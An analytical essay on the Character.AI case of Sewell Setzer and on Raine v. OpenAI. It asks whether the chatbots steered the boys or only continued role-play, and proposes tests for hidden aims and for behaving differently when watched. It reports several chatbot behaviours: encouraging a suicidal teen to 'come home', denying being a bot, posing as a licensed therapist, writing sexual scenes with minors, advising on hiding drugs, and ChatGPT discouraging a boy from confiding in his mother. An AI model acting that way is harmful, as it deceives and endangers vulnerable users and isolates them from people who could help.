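"Going home" is an old expression for dying, common in hymns and funeral notices, and the model's training data almost certainly included it. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), a Dr Whiteside said that chatbots should have hard stops on language that romanticises suicide, such as "going home". But the interview appeared nearly two years after Sewell's death, and his case may have helped make the phrase notorious, so the interview isn't good evidence of what a careful engineer would have thought of in early 2024.

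The model had only the text in its context window to distinguish the two meanings. That text did not include his journal or his searches in other apps, and it would have included the fact that his parents had taken his phone only if he had mentioned it. It may not have shown that he had been away, because chat text doesn't necessarily include dates. The winter conversation about suicide would have been a strong clue, but it was available only if he was continuing the same chat and it still fit in the window, or if a memory feature had saved it.

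The odds calculation for a chatbot's lines also works for a user's, and it shows how much the surrounding text matters. Suppose one in 10,000 users who write "I could come home right now" to a romantic character means dying. If everything else in the context window is equally likely either way, the chance stays at one in 10,000 and a reunion scene is the obvious continuation. If the window also includes a recent remark about wanting to die, and such remarks are 500 times as common among users who mean dying as among those who don't, the chance rises to about 5 per cent.

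These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why text prediction is a poor safeguard. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the boy is about to kill himself, a reunion is still far more likely, so a model that continues the likelier story will write "please do". A person who saw the same 5 per cent chance would stop the role-play and ask him whether he was planning to kill himself.

### Missing a danger and aiming at it

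The model could have written the same five words, beginning "please do", with or without intending Setzer's death. If it wrote them because the scene looked like a reunion, it failed to recognise a danger. To intend his death, it would have needed some representation of that outcome and to have favoured those words because they made his death more likely.

We can tell role-play from steering by how the system behaves once the meaning is plain. In the winter conversation, Setzer wrote plainly about suicide, and the Daenerys character pleaded with him to live. That exchange happened weeks earlier and in a different scene, so it can't show for certain how the model would have replied on the last evening, but it is the closest example in the published chats.

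The distinction does little to excuse the company. A product for teenagers ought to notice such things, and Whiteside's proposal restricts what the chatbot may write, so the model would not even have needed to work out what Sewell meant. A 14-year-old would lose almost nothing if a chatbot never wrote "come home" to him, even though the phrase is nearly always harmless in a romance.

### The message from the last minutes

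Garcia spoke of "other heartbreaking statements" from her son's last minutes, but the filing of 8 September 2025, which she cites as Exhibit B, describes only one, the confidential message to his chatbot character. Her lawyers call it "powerful evidence of the causal link" between his chats and his death.

The lawyers were answering a narrow legal argument when they wrote this. Noam Shazeer wanted the court to drop him from the case, arguing that he had no ties to Florida. He also argued that nobody had shown that misuse of the company's corporate form had caused the harm. The lawyers replied that causation was a question for a jury and pointed to Sewell's message. They also blamed Shazeer for, among other things, rushing a dangerous product to market and failing to build in adequate monitoring.

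If Sewell wrote, for instance, that he was going to die so that he could be with Daenerys, the message would be strong evidence connecting the app to his death, but it wouldn't be evidence of the model's aims or explain why it wrote what it did.

The lawyers singled out something Sewell wrote rather than something the chatbot wrote. This is weak evidence that Daenerys did not respond to a plain statement of intent by urging him on, since such a reply would probably have been the most damaging line in the case. The evidence is weak because many passages are missing from the public copy and lawyers choose quotations that suit their argument.

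The lawyers place the withheld message "just minutes" before his death, and the four public lines seem to have come moments before he died. If they were all in one chat, the withheld message was probably still in the context window when the model wrote "please do".

### How the missing messages could change the verdict

Suppose Sewell wrote plainly that he was about to end his life. If Daenerys begged him not to, and he then switched to talking about coming home, the evening would repeat the pattern of the earlier chats within a few minutes. The model would have missed the danger while his warning was still in its context window. That would be much worse for the company, but it would make deliberate steering only slightly more likely.

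The case for steering would be much stronger if the character encouraged Setzer in reply to an explicit mention of suicide. In the published chats, she responds to such mentions by pleading with him not to do it, and ordinary role-play would give no reason to expect encouragement instead. Even so, encouragement would not be conclusive. Love stories include death pacts, and Setzer had once suggested that they die together, so the model might have been continuing that plot.

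If he never stated his intent, the verdict is about the same as it would be from the four lines alone. The message might still be heartbreaking and might still explain why he died, but the model would have had less evidence of his intent.

The chatbot may instead have used the phrase first, in an earlier chat. Barron writes that Sewell started talking about "coming home" late in 2023. But in the messages Barron quotes from that exchange, Sewell writes about being "finally together" and seeing each other, and only Daenerys writes "come home". Barron may be summarising other messages in which Sewell used the phrase first. The character's description could also have suggested it, and Sewell may have influenced that description, since Techdirt's *Human Problems* says he customised the chatbot to be Daenerys.

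If the phrase did come from the chatbot, Setzer later said goodbye in words he had taken from it. That would be steering in the sense that the chatbot set a direction his own messages hadn't, and it would strengthen the case that the chats contributed to his death. It would add less to the case that the chatbot had an aim, because "come home" is very close to "when we're finally together". Stronger evidence of an aim would be a message in which Daenerys connected home with dying, or one in which she returned to the idea of home after he had dropped it.

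A plan would also have to persist from late 2023 to the end of February. By then the earlier exchange had probably left the context window, unless the app's memory feature preserved it. Sewell remembered what the character had written, and he may have been the only link between the two exchanges.

### Making the case for steering

Futurism's *Push You Around* reports that, before the end, the chatbot "had begun urging him" to come home. The four lines alone don't support this, since he promises to come home before the chatbot asks him to. The description is fairer when the exchange from late 2023 is included, and a good case for steering would start with that exchange.

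Both times, the urgency came from Daenerys. Her earlier questions about suicide show that the model could write a character who asks what he means. When such a question would have mattered most, the model had her give him her blessing instead. By then he had spent months treating her wishes as obligations. If the company's training favoured replies that drew users closer, it would have pushed the model towards such replies whenever he talked about leaving his own life for hers, whichever of them had raised the subject.

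This argument about the product is persuasive, but it gives little reason to think the system had an aim, because the four lines show no sign that it adapted. Sewell doesn't refuse or hesitate in them, so the system had no resistance to overcome. A model that was only playing Daenerys would probably write replies like these nearly as often as a system with an aim would, so they should barely change a reader's estimate of whether there was one.

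### The moral panic argument

Some critics think the affair is an overreaction. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* compares the lawsuit with earlier suits by parents who blamed a child's death on Ozzy Osbourne's songs, the online game EverQuest or the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. Such suits generally failed, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because the parents struggled to prove that a song or a show had caused a suicide.

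Freethink interprets the last exchange as fantasy role-play and suggests that the chatbot may have been asking Sewell to come home to the fictional world of *Game of Thrones*. It adds that millions of people role-play with chatbots, and many probably act out crises they aren't having. Both points fit the text, and the four lines the model received could have come from a boy in real danger or from one enjoying a sad story.

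The comparison with songs is weaker. A recorded song is the same whoever plays it, but Sewell asked a question and seconds later got an answer written for him, in the voice of a character he loved. Freethink acknowledges that chatbots are interactive, but mostly to explain why the chats seem more sinister than they are. Interactivity also gives a chatbot more ways to influence someone.

Freethink also takes the innocent reading of the chats as a reason to doubt that they caused his death. But if the model told him to come because it mistook his words for role-play, that mistake could have contributed to his death. Freethink partly concedes this when it notes that the chatbot failed to warn anyone, and that lawyers could argue this was negligent.

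### What the messages may have caused

To estimate how much the last reply mattered, one would have to compare it with a different reply at the same moment:

P(death | "please do") − P(death | a reply that tried to stop him)

Barron reports that police found searches on Sewell's phone showing that he had made preparations. Character.AI was the last thing open on the screen, so he had probably made these preparations before the final messages. The last reply is therefore unlikely to have given him the idea.

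A reply that stepped out of the role-play and asked where he was might still have delayed him. He phrased his last message as a question, and people close to suicide are often undecided until very late. It is also possible that he had already decided and was saying goodbye in a way he knew would get a kind reply.

Garcia's broader claim doesn't depend on the last reply. The harms she alleges could have occurred even if every reply her son received was faithful role-play. In her original complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), she alleges that he lost so much sleep because he depended on the app that his school cited him six times for lateness and once disciplined him for falling asleep in class. She also alleges that the lost sleep worsened his depression, and that he felt guilty about using the app without his parents' knowledge.

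The attachment may also have comforted him at times. In a journal entry that the complaint quotes, he listed "my life," "not being lonely" and his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. The app may still have harmed him, since someone can depend on a thing that is making him worse. But the entry complicates a simple account of steady harm, and it may help explain why losing his phone hurt so much.

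In *Move fast and kill kids*, Berens reports a comment by Benjamin Karney, a psychology professor at UCLA, that Sewell had other challenges. Sewell also had access to lethal means at home. A death can have several causes, each of which made it more likely, so these facts conflict with Garcia's claim less directly than people on both sides tend to assume.

Freethink calls for rigorous studies before drawing conclusions about chatbots and young people's mental health. Such studies would help with policy, but they might not settle what happened to one boy, because the average effect across many teenagers could be close to zero even if a few were seriously harmed. In Sewell's case, the months of attachment seem more likely to have contributed to his death than the last five words, but their effect is much harder to separate from everything else that was going wrong in his life.

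## Consistency across chats, characters and accounts

Garcia writes in her complaint that Daenerys "seemed to remember" Sewell. If the system kept information about him between chats, it could have built on any influence it had already gained. If nothing carried over, a ten-month plan would have had to start again in every new chat or depend on Sewell to carry it from one chat to the next.

The company encouraged people to think its characters had memories. Garcia quotes its marketing promise that they could "hear you, understand you, and remember you", but the app's memory was more limited.

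### What could carry over

| Possible source of consistency | What it could affect | Available to Sewell? |
|---|---|---|
| The character's definition and greeting | Every chat with that character, whoever the user is | Yes |
| The user persona | Any chat in which he used it, with any character | Yes, though its influence is uncertain |
| Earlier messages | Later replies in the same chat, while they fit in the context window | Yes |
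| Pinned and automatic memories | Probably the same chat | Unclear |
| "Chat memories" | Probably the same chat | No, they came in 2025 |
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Every chat that uses that model | Yes, though the company may have changed models |

The memory features are hard to date. *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* (Wang, 2025) reports that the company gave all users a field for key facts in May 2025, more than a year after Sewell's death. Subscribers already had pinned and automatic memories by then, but Wang doesn't mention when those began. Sewell started paying in late 2023. Garcia's October 2024 list of subscriber perks included faster replies and a supporter badge but no memory feature, so Sewell may never have had one.

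Even the later memory features seem to have worked mostly within a single chat. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Adds Chat Memories* quotes a user asking why the new memory field reset when they started another chat. According to a guide by Flowith (2026), a new chat begins from the greeting without information from earlier chats, and characters that seem to recall old themes are usually drawing on their definition. Neither blog is a strong source. Blockchain.News describes a later tool as keeping pinned messages for "future chats", but it is unclear whether that means separate chats.

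### How far back Daenerys could read

According to a June 2024 post by the company's engineers, reproduced in Park's *Character.AI* (2024), the average message on the app had 180 earlier messages in the same chat. That would be the average if every chat had 361 messages, since the average message in a chat of *N* messages has (*N* − 1)/2 before it. Real chats vary a lot in length, but very long ones were clearly common, and Sewell may have kept a single chat with Daenerys going for weeks.

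The engineers also explain that the model processed text in a series of layers, most of which could look back only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. One layer in six could use everything in the context window. The engineers found that this design did little harm on their tests, including one in which the model had to find a detail buried in a long text. So Daenerys could probably pick up an old detail in a long chat.

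The post doesn't give the total length of the window. If the window holds *L* tokens, the definition and other fixed text take up *d*, and an average message takes up *m*, then the number of messages the model can read is about

(*L* − *d*) / *m*

To use invented figures, if the context window held 8,000 tokens, other text took up 1,000 of them, and messages averaged 70 tokens each, the window would hold 100 messages. A boy who chatted for hours could get through that many in an evening. The real window may have been much longer. It may also have changed while he was using the app, because Character.AI's engineers had cut the cost of running the service by a factor of 33 since late 2022.

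ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* summarises a talk by a Character.AI employee, who described a tool for shortening chats that no longer fit in the model's context window. The tool cut less important text first and never removed the character's definition. If the app already worked this way when Sewell used it, a promise Daenerys made in the summer could have been cut by the winter while her replies stayed possessive, because the model would have received her definition for every reply.

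The company also stored some of the model's calculations between messages and reused them when a new request began with the same text as an earlier one. This only avoided repeating the same calculations and was not a form of memory.

ZenML's summary describes a bug in this system that could have looked like persistence. The software failed to index users' messages, so new models under test were in effect given one character message after another, with no user messages in between. A character affected by such a bug might return to its own theme however often the user changed the subject. The engineers took three months to find the cause. The summary doesn't date the bug, and there is no sign that it affected Sewell's chats, but someone with the company's logs should rule it out before treating persistence as evidence of an aim.

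### Whether his chats changed the model

Garcia describes a closed loop in which users' chats went back into training, which could have carried something of Sewell's conversations into later ones. She does not say how long the loop took. According to ZenML, the company built its own models from the start, and a major training run could take three months. The company could have fine-tuned a finished model faster.

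In *Character.AI's Kaiju*, Ellis (2025) summarises the company's later account of its in-house Kaiju models, which came in three sizes, from 13 billion to 110 billion parameters. The company trained each model further with reinforcement learning based on user feedback before releasing it. Ellis doesn't identify the model that Sewell used or say how often the company repeated this training.

Sewell's chats would have been a tiny part of the training data. At the 30,000 messages per second that ZenML reports, the app handled about 2.6 billion a day. If his chats produced 200 messages a day, they made up about one in 13 million. Models sometimes memorise text, but mostly text that recurs many times in training. Users also share the same model weights, so a model that had somehow learned about "Daenero" could have mentioned him to a stranger who used the same name.

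Training could still have given every character similar habits, such as clinginess. But if the company replaced the model during those ten months, an aim stored in the weights would have had to carry over to the new model or arise again in it.

### The claim that she remembered him

Garcia gives no example of Daenerys remembering something, so there is no particular message to check. If Sewell returned to an existing chat, Daenerys could have mentioned what he had written the night before, because it was probably still in the model's context window.

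He also repeated the story to her in his messages. In his first published message on the last evening, he promised to come home and said he loved her. Even a chatbot with no record of earlier chats could have answered that as a lover who had been waiting for him. In the exchange about loyalty, he wrote that he was trying to get back to her so they could be together "again", telling the model that they had a past and were now apart.

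Another character shows how easily a chatbot can seem to know someone. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida reproduced a chat in which Sewell greeted Rhaenyra Targaryen as his aunt. She called him Jaeden, although nobody had used that name earlier in the excerpt. His user persona could have supplied it even in their first conversation. Her remark about how he had grown up suggested that she had known him for years, which would be natural for an aunt in a story.

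Daenerys would show carry-over between chats only if she produced a specific, correct detail from another chat that Sewell hadn't repeated and that wasn't in her definition, his user persona or a saved memory. For example, if he had told her in July that he had quit basketball and she asked about it in a new chat in October, that would be hard to explain without carry-over. None of the three exchanges in the court order contains such a detail. Even a clear case would mainly show that the app had an undocumented memory feature, since a model can use a stored fact without pursuing a plan.

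Sewell seems to have believed that Daenerys went on living between their chats. In the undated journal entry about the two of them getting depressed and going "crazy" when apart, he also wrote that he could not go a single day without her. Garcia cites the entry as evidence of what the app's human-like design did to him, and it is good evidence of that. But the model did not run on his chat until he sent a message, so if Daenerys told him she had been miserable without him, the model generated that after he came back. Believing it would have given him a reason to hurry back for her sake as well as his own.

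### One boy and many characters

The table lists the characters that Garcia or Barron connects with Sewell. Aegon was both one of his user personas and a chatbot, so a reader who sees the name in a screenshot has to check whether it refers to Sewell or the chatbot.

| Character | What is public | User persona |
|---|---|---|
| Daenerys Targaryen | Romance, sexual role-play, suicide, coming home | Aegon, Daenero |
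| Rhaenyra Targaryen | Family affection that became sexual | Jaeden |
| Viserys Targaryen | A screenshot that Garcia includes among the sexual exchanges | Not stated |
| Aegon Targaryen | Only that they talked | Not stated |
| Mrs. Barnes, a teacher | A scene that became sexual | Aegon |
| "Therapist" | Only that they talked | Not stated |
| "Are You Feeling Lonely" | Only that they talked | Not stated |
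| "Are-you-feeling-okay" | It urged him to seek help | Not stated |

The last two may be the same character under slightly different names. Garcia also includes screenshots of a "licensed CBT therapist" character with at least 27.4 million chats. This may be the "Therapist" in the table. Her team took the screenshots in August 2024, so they don't show what the character wrote to Sewell.

Garcia gives two user names for Setzer, which suggests he had at least two accounts. One contains the letters JT, probably for Jaeden Targaryen, and the other looks like random keystrokes. Garcia writes that at least once he borrowed her computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new email account so that he could get a new Character.AI account. The random-looking name may belong to that account, though she doesn't connect them.

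It is less suspicious than it may seem that a queen, her relatives and a teacher all became romantic or sexual with the same boy. They probably ran on the same model or closely related ones, and he was writing to all of them, sometimes leading the romance himself. Marriages between relatives are also part of the Targaryens' story in the books and television series, so the model had probably learned to associate the family with such marriages.

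A shared cause makes several similar chats much less surprising than they look. Suppose half of all users want romance. Characters turn romantic with 90 per cent of those users and with 10 per cent of the others, so each character has a 50 per cent chance with a randomly chosen user. Treating five characters as independent would put the chance that all five turn romantic at (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. The actual chance is

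½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why five romantic characters are little more evidence than one. The lawyers also had a reason to select the sexual chats.

The counsellor character advised Sewell to seek help, which is slight evidence against a common aim among the characters. But he had gone to that character in distress, so both the persona and his messages were different.

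The same character could also behave differently from one chat to the next. Garcia's team made one called Clean Talker and instructed it never to curse. When asked for a list of swear words, it gave one immediately. In a new chat with the same definition, Garcia writes, it hesitated before giving some. Two chats are too few to show how often each response occurred.

### What a stronger test would need

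To test properly for steering, researchers would open a new account, leave the user persona blank and choose an unrelated character, such as a cooking teacher. They would write down the suspected aim beforehand, such as getting the user to abandon his life for the character's world, and keep anything close to it out of their own messages. They would run many such chats and repeat them with another company's model. If Character.AI's cooking teachers kept pressing users to leave their lives behind and the other model's didn't, the cause would probably be Character.AI's training.

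That would be evidence about users in general. An aim directed at Sewell in particular would also need some way of recognising him. If the weights stay fixed and no memory feature is active, then for two separate chats A and B, with *c*ᴮ as the text in B's context window,

P(reply in B | *c*ᴮ, chat A) = P(reply in B | *c*ᴮ)

Without memory across chats, one chat can influence another only through what Sewell brings to it. A model could still form the same aim in each chat from cues in his messages, much as the model that Williams and colleagues trained picked out susceptible users. But a plan that depends on tracking progress from chat to chat is very unlikely, unless a character got Sewell to carry the information, perhaps by asking him to repeat a phrase in his next chat.

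No public evidence meets this test. The closest is a June 2024 chat between a character and a member of Garcia's team, who was using an account registered to a 13-year-old. The character invited the tester to "come to my reality", which resembles Daenerys's "come home". But the tester had introduced the idea of leaving by writing, just before, about not wanting to be here anymore, and the character had worried that it was too dangerous, according to Garcia. A model that tends to welcome unhappy lovers into the story would probably write this to many people, which is alarming in a product for children.

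Sewell's own accounts could provide a rougher test, if the company still has the records. On a new account, the Daenerys chatbot would have had no old chats to draw on, and he would have had to set up his user persona again. The test would examine what the chatbot wrote on each new account before he described their relationship.

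## Claims to be real and signs of concealment

In the messages transcribed in Garcia's complaint and the court order, no character asks Sewell to keep their relationship secret or to hide anything from his parents. Characters on the app did make false claims about what they were, and Garcia treats these claims as deception. Some of them were deceptive, but that doesn't mean the system had a hidden aim.

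People use the word "deception" for several things in this case. A character can say something false as part of the story. A bot can deny being a machine to someone who sincerely wants to know. A company can fail to make clear what its customers are talking to. A system can also hide its own aims or actions. Only the last of these would suggest that the system was working towards a goal.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it is |
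|---|---|---|
| Daenerys tells Sewell she would die if she lost him | His chats | A false statement within the story |
| A character claims to be a "licensed CBT therapist" | A character he allegedly used, in screenshots from August 2024 | A false credential |
| "I'm not a bot" | A test in August 2024 | A denial of being a machine |
| Typing dots | The app | A design choice by the company |
| A notice that characters' words are made up | The app | Partial disclosure by the company |
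| Advice on hiding drugs from parents | Tests by Garcia's team | Help with a user's secret |
| A request to keep the relationship secret | No published message | It would be a sign of concealment |

### Denials of being a machine

The clearest example of a character denying it was a bot comes from a test that Garcia's team ran nearly six months after Sewell died. The tester registered as a 13-year-old, and the app recommended a character called Mental Health Helper. When the tester asked the character if she was a real doctor, she replied, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot." Garcia alleges in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that many characters, if not most, insist they are real when asked.

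A child who asks a chatbot whether it is a real person probably wants a true answer, so the chatbot's claim to be real was dangerous. But a language model would tend to make this claim by default, because in the human writing it learns from, a support agent who is asked "are you a real person?" usually says yes. A company has to train or instruct its model to answer differently, and the reply suggests that Character.AI had not done this well enough.

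Garcia goes further and alleges that the company programmed its characters to claim to be real. It could have done so by adding a hidden instruction to every chat never to admit to being an AI, but she doesn't quote one. Her allegation also covers characters that claim to be whatever they resemble, so it would include a Daenerys who insisted she was a queen, which is very different from assuring a child that a human is typing.

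None of the published messages shows Sewell asking Daenerys whether she was real. Garcia pointed out in the Senate that Daenerys didn't say she wasn't human. That is normal in role-play, but the role-play should have stopped when Sewell mentioned suicide.

Sewell may not have held the false belief that these denials encourage, that a human was writing to him. His journal entries about shifting to Westeros would make little sense if he had. He seems to have believed, or half believed, that Daenerys existed in another world. If the chatbot had told him it was software, he might have stopped believing this, or he might have fit the disclosure into the story.

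### The characters that posed as therapists

Garcia alleges that the "licensed CBT therapist" character (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy) gave Sewell what it presented as licensed mental health advice. She makes this claim "on information and belief" and quotes no message from those chats. The user who made the character may have written the label, in which case a person invented the licence and the model continued the role-play.

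In the complaint, Daenerys and the therapist are separate characters. In her Senate testimony, however, Garcia described Sewell's "companion" chatbot as both a romantic partner and a psychotherapist who falsely claimed a licence, so a listener could easily have concluded that Daenerys had posed as his therapist.

Fiction is a weaker excuse for a therapist character than for a queen character, because some people who start a chat with a therapist want actual help. The company knew this. In August 2023, while Sewell was using the app, Noam Shazeer said on a podcast that customers talked of a video game character "who is now my new therapist".

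In the messages made public, no character advises Sewell not to mention the app to his human therapist or tells him he doesn't need the sessions. Such a message would be among the most important in the case.

### What the company told users

The app displayed a notice in small type that read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia argues that it was deliberately hard to see and that the characters contradicted it. She doesn't say when the company introduced the notice, so it is unclear what Sewell saw.

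The notice would have been a poor disclosure even in large type, because it doesn't mention a machine. Its warning that everything is made up would apply equally to a human pretending to be Daenerys. A child who had just read "I'm not a bot" would also have to work out whether that claim was made up.

Other features made the characters seem more human. While a reply was coming, the app showed the moving dots that messaging apps use when somebody is typing. Garcia calls this a trick because the model doesn't stop to consider its words. The dots correctly indicated that a reply was coming, but a plain progress bar would have done so without suggesting a person. The company also gave subscribers voices for characters around November 2023. Garcia believes Sewell used them, based on emails he received about them in January 2024, but that is thin evidence.

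She also lists stutters and sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", which she alleges the company programmed. Both are common in romantic fan fiction, so the model could have picked them up from its training text. The dots at the start of Daenerys's last message, "... please do my sweet king", look like a hesitation in the same style, though the model had not hesitated over anything.

A better notice might not have been enough. Researchers have known since the 1960s that people credit even crude chatbots with understanding, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Garcia quotes a Google paper on the chatbot LaMDA, co-written by Shazeer and De Freitas, which warns that people extend social expectations to human-like systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". So the founders had reason to expect strong attachments whatever the notice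 said. This supports Garcia's case against the company, but it has no bearing on whether the model had an aim.

### Secrecy from his parents

Sewell himself hid his use of the app. According to Garcia, when his parents took his phone at night or as a punishment, he tried to sneak it back or find an old device they had forgotten. A 14-year-old who is having sexual conversations and whose parents keep taking his phone can decide to hide his use without anyone suggesting it.

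A character could still have suggested the concealment. Evidence of that would be in the messages just before each episode, for instance before he used his mother's computer to open a new account. If Daenerys had proposed the new account or told him to delete their chats, ordinary romance would explain her messages less well, although secret lovers in fiction do hide from their families. None of the published messages contains such a suggestion. Her pleas for him to come back probably gave him a reason to get around his parents' rules, but they weren't instructions to hide.

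Garcia's account of those ten months doesn't allege that a character asked for secrecy, though her lawyers had good reason to include such a claim. They had few of the chats when they first sued, but by September 2025 they had the spreadsheet of messages. In the unredacted parts of their filing that month, they describe sexual exchanges and encouragement of suicide but no requests for secrecy. The filing had a narrow purpose, so they may have had such messages and left them out. The lack of any such allegation is still slight evidence that no character asked for secrecy. One character also urged Sewell to talk to his family.

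In tests by Garcia's team, a character called "Bad boy best friend" suggested to a tester posing as a 13-year-old how to hide drugs from a parent. Another, "Brainstormer", did the same when the tester asked for the best hiding place. These replies show the model helping a user conceal something, rather than concealing something itself. They suggest that a character might well have helped Sewell if he had asked how to keep using the app behind his parents' backs.

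There is also little sign that the characters behaved differently when somebody could catch them. In one test of just under an hour, Garcia's team triggered the company's content warning eight times, and the sexual replies continued. A system trying to avoid notice would have had reason to use milder words, but this is only weak evidence against concealment because the model may have had no information about the filter. The company refused to let Garcia read her son's last messages, but the model had no part in that refusal.

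### The comparison with ChatGPT and Adam Raine

A later case, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, contains much stronger evidence of a chatbot coming between a boy and his family. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, isolated their 16-year-old son Adam before he died by suicide in April 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project represents both the Raines and Garcia. As in Garcia's complaint, these are allegations, and the lawyers chose the chat excerpts.

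In late March, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of an injury from a suicide attempt and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT said it was noticeable and told him how he could cover it up. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me."

Three days later, after Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain for now. Within minutes Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room as a warning sign, so that somebody would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

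The reply was terrible and is hard to explain as ChatGPT following Adam's lead, because he had just said that he wanted his family to find out. Role-play also explains less here than it does for Daenerys, because nobody had asked ChatGPT to play a jealous lover.

But the line still needs the same test as hers, because much of it has a source in the conversation. Adam had told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his attempts, and he had complained that his mother failed to notice. They had already been talking about being seen, and ChatGPT had been presenting itself as the one who saw him. The object was also dangerous, so asking him to put it away resembles ordinary safety advice. The Raines' complaint omits some words between that request and the sentence about "this space", and those words could make the reply look more protective or more possessive.

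ChatGPT then offered to think through whom he might safely tell, "or we can keep it just here, just us". If it had been trying to isolate him, it would have had little reason to make the first offer. According to the complaint itself, ChatGPT also sometimes suggested getting help. A model trained to be warm and agreeable might well give such mixed responses, with terrible results, without planning to isolate anyone.

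Another exchange fits that explanation less well. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". Adam doesn't criticise his brother in the excerpt, so ChatGPT seems to have introduced the idea that the relationship was shallow. If it kept doing this with people Adam trusted, and did it more when he was about to turn to them, that would be good evidence of steering. Nothing in Sewell's published chats comes as close to showing steering.

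### Why the chats can't settle it

A transcript can reveal only an aim that the system hides badly. Suppose a system hides its aim so well that it writes exactly what a role-playing model would. Then for any transcript *t*,

P(*t* | hidden aim) = P(*t* | role-play)

The chatbot's claims to be real are equally likely with or without a hidden aim, a likelihood ratio of 1, so they don't change the odds that it had one. Finding no request for secrecy is only mildly reassuring, because that is likely in both cases too. Suppose the chance of a hidden aim starts at 1 per cent, and the chance that the published excerpts would include such a request is 20 per cent with a hidden aim and 2 per cent with ordinary role-play. Finding none then lowers the chance of a hidden aim to about 0.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with so few messages public, any reasonable ones would give a similarly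 small change.

The company's records would show whether hidden instructions told characters to deny being an AI, and whether the training rewarded replies that drew users away from other people. Garcia's lawyers cite about 15 pages of sworn testimony by De Freitas in connection with Sewell's characters, but don't reproduce his answers in the public filing.

A company's records of what it detected are evidence of what it could have acted on, but not of whether its chatbot was steering the user. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. They also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam. This isn't necessarily evidence of steering, because chatbots write more than their users. In one of Garcia's tests, the character wrote 4,135 words to the tester's 80.

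Researchers with access to the model could test directly for concealment. They could add a line outside the story telling the model either that staff will review the chat or that nobody will, and compare its replies. They would also need a version that mentions staff but not review, since the word "staff" alone might make the model more formal. If the model pleaded for secrecy mainly when told that nobody would review the chat, that would be hard to explain as role-play.

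Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it represents itself as a program while it writes "I'm a real person". Finding them would rule out simple confusion but not role-play, since an actor playing Hamlet also knows he isn't a prince. To show that the model was deceiving someone for its own ends, researchers would have to find that it denied being a machine more often when the denial would keep the user talking, whichever character it was playing.

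## Repeating the exchanges with other users

After Sewell's death, people testing Character.AI got replies much like the ones he had received. One character invited a tester into its own reality, and another moved from talk of suicide to sex. This makes it less likely that the system was targeting Sewell in particular, but a system that tried to draw in every user would produce the same results. Nobody has published a test that repeats his exchanges, or close copies of them, often enough to estimate how common such replies were.

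### The tests in the complaint

Garcia describes several tests in her complaint. The four in the table bear most directly on her son's chats.

| Test | What the tester did | What the character did |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell's aunt, some time after his death | Garcia doesn't describe her messages | Gave her "the same experience" as Sewell, whose talk of suicide had turned into sexual role-play |
| June 2024, a tester posing as a minor | Wrote "I don't want to be here anymore" | Worried that it was too dangerous, then answered "come to my reality" |
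| "Beth Dutton", undated | Created a character who would never kiss anyone or fall in love | Kissed the tester after a few exchanges |
| "CEO", August 2024, a tester posing as a 13-year-old | Wrote 80 words | Wrote 4,135 words and made the scene sexual |

The June 2024 test most resembles Sewell's last evening. The tester had no ten-month romance with the character, but the character still asked the tester to cross over into its world. The tester's words were also a plainer sign of suicidal thoughts than Sewell's "I could come home right now". Garcia argues that the character recognised the danger, because it first expressed worry that "something bad" might happen. But lovers in stories often hesitate before a risky reunion and then give in, so the worry may have been part of the scene.

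The aunt's test suggests that the turn from suicide to sex wasn't a response to anything particular about Sewell. The test would be more useful if Garcia had said how many times the aunt tried it and whether she wrote as a romantic partner.

The name Beth Dutton may have contributed to the kiss, since the character Beth Dutton in the television series *Yellowstone* has a long love affair that was probably described in the model's training data.

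If the system had singled Sewell out, other users should have received such replies less often than he did. The tests don't measure how often anyone received them, so they can't rule out that he was singled out. But they remove one reason to believe it, that the replies seem too personal to have been written for anyone else.

### How much a single run can show

If a tester tries a scene once and gets the reply in question, the tester can be fairly confident that the reply appears more than 5 per cent of the time, because a single try would miss a rarer reply more than 95 per cent of the time. But the rate could still be anything from 5 to 100 per cent. This also assumes that the tester would have reported a failure. If Garcia's team tried ten scenes and published the worst, the true rate could be much lower than 5 per cent.

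Garcia writes that her team ran the tests "in an effort to illustrate the defects" of the product. That is reasonable for a plaintiff, but it is a poor way to estimate how often such behavior occurs. She describes repeating only one test, with Clean Talker, the character told never to curse, and the character behaved differently the second time.

The testers may also have used a different system from Sewell's. Garcia believes that the company changed its settings around July 2024, when it raised the app's age rating to 17+. That summer, App Store reviewers complained that the characters used to be far more explicit. If Garcia is right, the June test ran on the older settings and the August tests on stricter ones, so the August results may understate what a child could have received in 2023.

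### Eighty words against 4,135

In the CEO chat, the character wrote about 52 words for every word the tester wrote. Garcia quotes some of the tester's messages, including "What's wrong?" and "I missed you, dad", and says that the tester began by talking as a child might to a parent. The tester wasn't asking for a sexual scene in messages like these, so user-led completion can't explain the whole chat. The character's greeting and definition may have steered the chat toward one, or the model may have had a strong tendency to write such scenes.

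The word counts don't show who led, though. A user who writes "kiss me" and gets a 200-word description of the kiss has led the scene with 1 per cent of the text. If he writes 500 words about his day and the character replies with a six-word demand that he stop seeing his friends, the character has led. How much a chatbot writes depends largely on its training and on the sample dialogue in its definition.

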